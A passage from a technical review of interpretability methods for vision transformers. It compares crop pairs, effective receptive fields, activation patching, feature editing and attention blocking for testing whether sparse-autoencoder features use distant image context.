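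Even that contrast may not apply to true outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no outliers in the small DINOv2 model. The model's longest tokens didn't favour patches that resemble their neighbours, and they predicted the category only 1.4 points better than ordinary tokens. *Decoding the Functional Roles* selected the longest 2.37 per cent of tokens, a share that Darcet and colleagues measured in the giant model. It therefore probably examined tokens that were slightly longer than average but otherwise ordinary.

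Baxevanakis et al. measured tokens at the model's output, where outliers can be hard to see. In the large DINOv2 model, for example, Jiang et al. and Ma et al. both saw token lengths drop sharply in the final layer. The small model could therefore have outliers in layer 8 that disappear later. But if they existed and had the same function as outliers in larger models, replacing them with poor copies should have changed the final tokens by more than 0.3 per cent. The study is good evidence about layer 8 of a small model, but it barely weakens the evidence for global information in larger ones.

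### Staying in place and recording appearance

Ro and colleagues also claim that low-CDS features carry local, detailed information. But a feature can stay on the same part of the photograph without encoding what that part looks like. For example, a "building" feature could cover the same wall in both crops without distinguishing a window from bare brick.

Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, measured these two properties separately in whole tokens. They trained models of four sizes with the original DINO method, with and without iBOT, a task used in DINOv2's training. iBOT hides some patches from one copy of the network and trains that copy to predict the other copy's description of them. Because the copy predicts descriptions rather than pixels, the task doesn't directly reward keeping visual detail.

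To measure matching, Weng and colleagues took a crop covering a tenth of a picture and enlarged it to the normal input size. For each patch of the crop, they found the most similar token in the full picture and checked whether it came from the cropped region. To measure appearance, they trained linear decoders to recover colours, edges and textures from each token and compared the results with the actual patch.

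In the small and base models, adding iBOT reduced matching accuracy in the last layer by 11.8 and 16.9 percentage points. Appearance remained about as easy to recover, and average colour and edges became easier. In the two larger models, matching improved by 3.3 and 4.0 points, but all six measures of appearance got worse in the last layer. A model can therefore become better at recognising the same place in two views while keeping less information about how it looks.

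A second experiment also separated matching accuracy from appearance. Near the end of training, Weng and colleagues added a penalty that kept the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. When the earlier version came from training without iBOT, matching accuracy in the base model rose from 24.8 to 40.8 per cent with little change in appearance. In the large model, the same step improved all six measures of appearance but reduced matching accuracy.

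The matching test differs from SCC because enlarging the crop changes the pixels in every patch, and a match counts as correct if it falls anywhere in the right region. It also uses whole tokens, so it can't show how individual SAE features behave. But it does show that consistency between two views is a poor substitute for measuring local information directly.

The study also weakens Ro and colleagues' other evidence that low-CDS features are local, which is that removing them greatly reduced segmentation accuracy. In the experiments of Weng and colleagues, iBOT improved segmentation at all four model sizes, including those where matching or the record of appearance got worse. A token can help with segmentation by encoding that its patch belongs to a building, whether or not it also encodes the building's windows. A more direct test would be to remove each CDS group in turn and measure how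 well a linear decoder can still recover the patch's own colours, edges and textures.

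## Checking the result by other causal tests

A crop pair can show that something outside the dog's flank affects the "dog" feature, but not whether it is the head, the legs or the lawn, or how it reaches the flank's token. Other methods can narrow this down, but each relies on its own assumption.

| Method | What the experimenter supplies | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop pair | Two images with a shared region | Change in tokens or activation maps | Only the context differs |
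| Effective receptive field | One image and one feature | A score for every input patch | A patch's share of the activation reflects its influence |
| Activation patching | Two images, and the tokens and layers to copy | Change in the output or in a later token | The model works normally on a mixture of two runs |
| Feature editing with a decoder | One image, one feature and the strength of the edit | A new picture | The decoder draws the edited tokens faithfully |
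| Attention blocking | One image and the connections to cut | Change in the output or in a later token | Cutting a connection disturbs little else |

### Tracing an activation back to the image

The effective receptive field of an internal value is the set of input patches that actually influence it in a given image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) estimates it for SAE features in a CLIP model with 24 layers and 14-pixel patches.

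They start from a feature's activation on one token and divide it among the tokens of the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed. They repeat this down to the input, giving every patch a score. For example, if the "dog" feature has an activation of 8 on a flank token and three-quarters of it came from the head's tokens, those tokens receive a total of 6, which is then divided among the tokens of the next layer down.

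Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, a longer study by the same group, give a simple version of this division for convolutional networks. If a vector *v* is the sum of several contributions c(1), c(2) and so on, the share of contribution *i* is

share(i) = c(i) · v / |v|²

The shares always add up to one. If the contributions are (8, 3) and (2, −3), their sum is (10, 0) and the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The second entries cancel, so the shares don't reflect them, but removing either contribution would leave the other's second entry uncancelled. A share therefore describes how an activation arose in one image, and may not predict what happens if a patch changes. AttnLRP, the rule that both studies use for transformers, is more elaborate because it handles attention, but it also divides up an activation that has already occurred.

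A feature that Han and colleagues named "Despair" shows why the location of an activation can mislead. In their example, the feature is most active on a patch of floor in the background, but its receptive field highlights a pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They report that the feature is active only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. A receptive field can suggest this rule but can't establish it, because it only shows how much each part of a picture containing both contributes to the activation. An overlapping pair could test the rule if both images contained the face and the floor but only one contained the pills.

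Han and colleagues checked their scores with an insertion test. They started with a blank image, added patches from the photograph in order of importance, and recorded how quickly the feature's activation returned. Ranking patches by receptive field restored the activation faster than ranking them by the feature's own activation, in layers throughout the model. It did slightly better even for features that are active on their own evidence. AttnLRP also did better than three other ways of computing the scores.

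Ranking patches by activation is a weak baseline for a feature like "Despair", because it adds the floor patches first. A stronger baseline would add the patches of the main objects first, without using the model. The test also shows only that the patches are enough to activate the feature on a blank canvas, which is unlike the model's training images. Deleting the same patches from the full photograph would show whether the feature's activation depends on them.

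Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and marked those whose most active patches didn't match their receptive fields. These "non-local" features were rare before layer 9, where all of them belonged to the CLS token. They became more common in later layers, reaching about 14 per cent at layer 22.

If those 100 features were a random sample, the 95 per cent interval around 14 per cent would run from about 9 to 22 per cent. The sample probably isn't random, because Han and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries. Its first features have to reconstruct the tokens without help from later ones, so they tend to capture the most common content. The "Despair" feature is number 6,824, far outside the sample. The count also depends on one group's judgement of what qualifies as a mismatch, which Han and colleagues acknowledge is subjective.

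Kim and colleagues describe the same approach more cautiously. The 2025 study said that the patches it found "causally drive" an activation. The 2026 study calls them attributional evidence, describes the insertion test as a proxy for whether that evidence is sufficient, and does not claim formal causal identification. It also adds a feature named "Three", whose active patches seem arbitrary but whose receptive field covers three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

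### Copying internal vectors into another run

Activation patching changes the model's internal activations instead of the image. The experimenter runs the model on a source image, saves some of its tokens, and substitutes them for the corresponding tokens during a run on a target image. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* to find the image patches that matter for a classification.

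For each patch of the photograph, they copy its tokens and those of its eight neighbours into the model's run on a plain white image, over the first two-thirds of the layers (16 of 24 in a large model). They then record the score for the photograph's category. The scores for all the patches form a heat map. In CLIP-L/14, each patch away from the border brings in only 9 tokens, and the other 247 still come from the white image.

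The copied tokens already contain context from the photograph. The flank's token from layer 10, for example, has been through ten rounds of attention, any of which could have added information from the animal's head. A high score for the flank could therefore reflect information from the head. Izadi and colleagues want the tokens to keep this context, because a patch of pixels pasted into a white image would lose the role it had in the full picture. As a result, their map shows where useful information is stored, which may differ from where it entered the model.

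Their other results fit this account. Copying only the early layers worked less well than copying up to the middle ones, and copying a single token worked less well than including its neighbours. Replacing the white blank image with black or noise hardly changed the scores that measure how well the map predicts the model's behaviour.

In CLIP-L/14, the highest point of the map lay on the object in 74 per cent of photographs, compared with 56 per cent for the best of nine other methods. In the large DINOv2 model, the figure was only 41 per cent. This could be because background tokens in that model hold information about the object, though the other methods also did poorly on it.

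A second source image would separate the patch's own content from what its token has absorbed from context. The experimenter would take two photographs with the same flank in the same place, one with the head and one without, and copy the flank's token from each into the same white run. The flank's pixels are identical in both photographs, so any difference in the score must come from context. Huang and Chang did much the same when they copied the square's token between two pictures of black shapes.

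### Editing a feature and looking at the result

Gu and colleagues change one SAE feature and turn the edited tokens back into a picture. In the notation used earlier, they replace a token *t* with

t′ = t + (γ − 1) · a(j) · d(j)

where a(j) is the feature's activation, d(j) its dictionary vector and γ the strength of the edit. Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature and 2 doubles it. They edit the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80 per cent of the feature's total activation (and never fewer than four), just before the model's last layer. A separate network, trained to rebuild images from patch tokens, then draws the result.

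The bird photographs that most activated one feature all showed pale tail feathers, so the feature could have stood for the colour, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. Increasing the feature turned the tail white without changing its pose. In the prediction test described earlier, adding the edited pictures to the examples of high and low activation raised GPT-5.6's accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight combinations of vision model and dataset, and lowered it by 0.7 points in the eighth.

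Editing a feature's activation shows what the feature adds to the picture, but not what in the image normally activates it, because the experimenter sets the activation by hand. If doubling the "dog" feature on the flank made the fur thicker, that would favour the interpretation that the feature detects fur. The feature could still be one that normally activates on the flank only when a head is also visible.

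The pictures also depend on the decoder. Gu and colleagues edited features and checked whether each one responded in the intended direction. Features of patch tokens did so in 64.4 per cent of cases, where chance would give about 50, and features of the CLS token did so in 87.0 per cent. The decoder takes only patch tokens, so they couldn't edit CLS features directly. Instead, they calculated which patch features most affect the CLS feature and changed those together.

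This also shows which patch features support an image-level feature. In one example, the most influential patch feature was active everywhere except on the object, like the "Elsewhere" features that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2. An image-level feature that looks local in the decoded picture may therefore depend on evidence that isn't local.

Editing the image and editing the feature can give very different results. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried both on eight hand-picked features of a convolutional network that recognises aircraft. The features responded to parts such as landing gear and cabin windows. Sharma blurred the image region matching the 3 by 3 cells around each feature's most active cell in the network's final 7 by 7 grid.

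| Intervention | Fall in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the region around the feature's peak | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same size | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero in every cell | 0.098 | 0% |

Blurring the region had 46 times as much effect as removing the feature. The two results are compatible, because the region contains evidence that reaches the classifier through many features, and removing one feature leaves the others in place. Later layers can't have made up for the missing feature, since only averaging and the classifier follow the layer that Sharma edited. So even when blurring near a feature's peak has a large effect, we learn little about how much that feature contributes.

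Sharma's measurements of the features themselves give more direct evidence about context. Blurring only the most active cell lowered a feature's activation by 0.31 on average, while blurring its neighbours too lowered it by 1.58. Even in a convolutional network, these features evidently depended on much more of the image than the cell where they peaked. The larger blur also affects pixels close to the central cell, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure the effect of distant context alone.

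### Following the attention

Since patches exchange information only through attention, one can look for the route by which an object affects the background beside it. Kumar and Jain calculated how much each background token receives from the object's patches in a given layer:

u(p) = sum over the object's patches o of A(p, o) · v(o)

Here A(p, o) is the attention weight from background patch *p* to object patch *o*, and v(o) is the value vector. They computed this update in the full image and in the crop, and measured how much it changed. They then tested whether the change helped predict the background token's instability, defined as the cosine distance between its two versions.

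They used 250 photographs and about 56,000 background tokens for each combination of layers. A baseline regression predicted instability from the token's position, its distance from the object, and the lengths of the tokens and updates. The table shows the share of variance explained before and after they added the change in the updates as a predictor.

| | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with registers |
|---|---|---|
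| Layer of the background tokens | 7 | 9 |
| Layer of the attention updates | 5 | 10 |
| Baseline | 0.048 | 0.148 |
| With changes in the updates | 0.269 | 0.367 |
| Gain | 0.222 | 0.218 |
| Gain after shuffling the changes | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The shuffle swapped the changes in updates among tokens at similar distances from an object. This almost eliminated the gain, so distance alone can't explain it. In the model without registers, average instability was 0.190 for the tenth of tokens whose updates changed least and 0.337 for the tenth whose updates changed most.

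Kumar and Jain give three reasons for caution. They calculated one of the added variables partly from the change in the background token, which is what the regression predicts, so the gains are upper limits. They also chose the best of 36 combinations of layers for each model and didn't test the choice on new images. And in the model with registers, the best attention layer comes after the layer whose tokens it predicts, so it can't cause their instability.

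Position could also explain this correlation, because the crop's new positional embeddings can change both the attention to the object and the background token. The two would then vary together even if the object had no influence on the background. Kumar and Jain ran this analysis before adding the control for image position and didn't repeat it afterwards. That control removed the halo in the models without registers.

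One proposed experiment would test the route directly. The experimenter would block attention from background patches to object patches in the selected layer and measure whether the halo shrinks in later layers. For comparison, the experimenter would also block a matched set of connections between background patches. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes blocking a connection by setting the attention score between two tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero.

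Blocking a token's attention to an object makes the token's other attention weights grow, as cropping does. If the object had 30 per cent of the attention, they grow by 43 per cent. The token can therefore change even if the object's information didn't matter. A fair comparison would block background connections with the same total weight, even if that takes more of them. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow* adds that damage from blocking a connection doesn't show that the model relies on it in normal use.

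If blocking the connection had no effect, the object could still influence the background by another route. Its information might reach the background token through a neighbouring patch or the CLS token, or in a different layer. Even if the direct connection were blocked in every layer, information could still pass through other tokens.

### One feature through three tests

Suppose the "dog" feature has an activation of 8 on one patch of the flank in the full photograph. The experimenter runs the model on a crop that keeps the flank and its patch positions but leaves out the head, and the activation falls to 3. In the receptive field for the full photograph, the head accounts for 60 per cent of the activation. When the experimenter blocks the flank token's attention to the head in every layer, again using the full photograph, the activation falls to 3.5.

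In this case, all three tests point to a feature that uses the head and receives the information mostly by the direct route. Other combinations would lead to different conclusions:

| Activation in the crop without the head | Main source in the receptive field | Activation with attention to the head blocked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Head | Falls | The flank token gets evidence directly from the head |
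| Falls | Head | Stays | The evidence from the head arrives through other tokens |
| Falls | Flank | Stays | The crop had some other effect, such as greater attention to the remaining patches |
| Stays | Head | Stays | The legs or outline can replace the head, or the receptive field is wrong |
| Stays | Flank | Falls | Blocking disturbed the token by raising its other attention weights |
| Stays | Flank | Stays | The feature responds to fur, or to context that none of the tests changed |

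When only the receptive field suggests that the head matters, removing the head and legs together would be a useful further test. If the activation then fell, either part alone was probably enough to sustain it, and the receptive field had attributed part of the activation to each. If the activation still didn't fall, the receptive field would be the more doubtful result.

Agreement between the crop and the blocked attention is weaker evidence than it seems, because both tests remove the head from the flank token's attention and increase the weights on whatever remains. A feature that responded only to that increase would fall in both tests. The receptive field avoids this problem because it comes from an unaltered run, though it has other kinds of error. The experimenter could also crop out or block a piece of lawn that gets as much of the flank token's attention as the head does. If the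 activation fell just as far, the head would have little to do with the drop.

The table treats each outcome as all or nothing, but partial effects will be common. In the example, the activation falls by 5 in the crop and by 4.5 when the experimenter blocks the direct route. The difference of 0.5 isn't necessarily the effect of indirect routes, because the two interventions raise the other weights by different amounts and their effects needn't add up.

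### Comparing CDS with the size of the receptive field

The effective receptive field is a more direct measure than the CDS of how much of the image a feature uses, so the obvious check is to compute both for the same features. No published study appears to have done this. Ro and colleagues cite Han and colleagues only as earlier work on features in vision models.

About 14 per cent of the features that Han and colleagues inspected at layer 22 were non-local, and a similar share of the features in CLIP-L/14, 14.9 per cent, have a high CDS. The similarity may well be a coincidence, since the two studies used different CLIP models, layers and types of SAE. It also doesn't imply that the same features belong to both groups. If the two properties were unrelated, only about 2 per cent of features would have both.

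A comparison would need a number for the size of a receptive field, which Han and colleagues show only as a map. One option is the reach, the average distance between the patch *q* where the feature is active and the patches that supply its evidence:

reach = sum over patches p of |A(p)| · d(p, q) / sum over patches p of |A(p)|

Here A(p) is the score of patch *p* in the receptive field, and d(p, q) is its distance from *q* on the grid. Another measure is the width, the smallest number of patches that together hold 80 per cent of the total score. The reach and the width can differ greatly. If the pills in the "Despair" picture supplied all the evidence and covered six patches, each about ten patches from the floor, the reach would be about 10 but the width at most 6. Ro and colleagues define information scope as the spatial extent over which a feature gathers evidence, and this is closer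 to the width.

The comparison should use the same SAE and photographs for both scores. Comparing all 32,768 features in CLIP-L/14, with five photographs per feature, would require 163,840 receptive fields, each needing a forward and a backward pass. A random sample of 1,000 features would require only 5,000.

Features that are mostly active on outlier tokens should form a separate group. They tend to have a high CDS and probably also a wide receptive field, so they alone could produce a strong correlation across the whole dictionary. If the CDS also rose with receptive field width among the remaining features, it would be a useful measure of scope. If it didn't, a high CDS would mainly identify outlier features, and "Elsewhere" features would probably have a low CDS and a wide receptive field.
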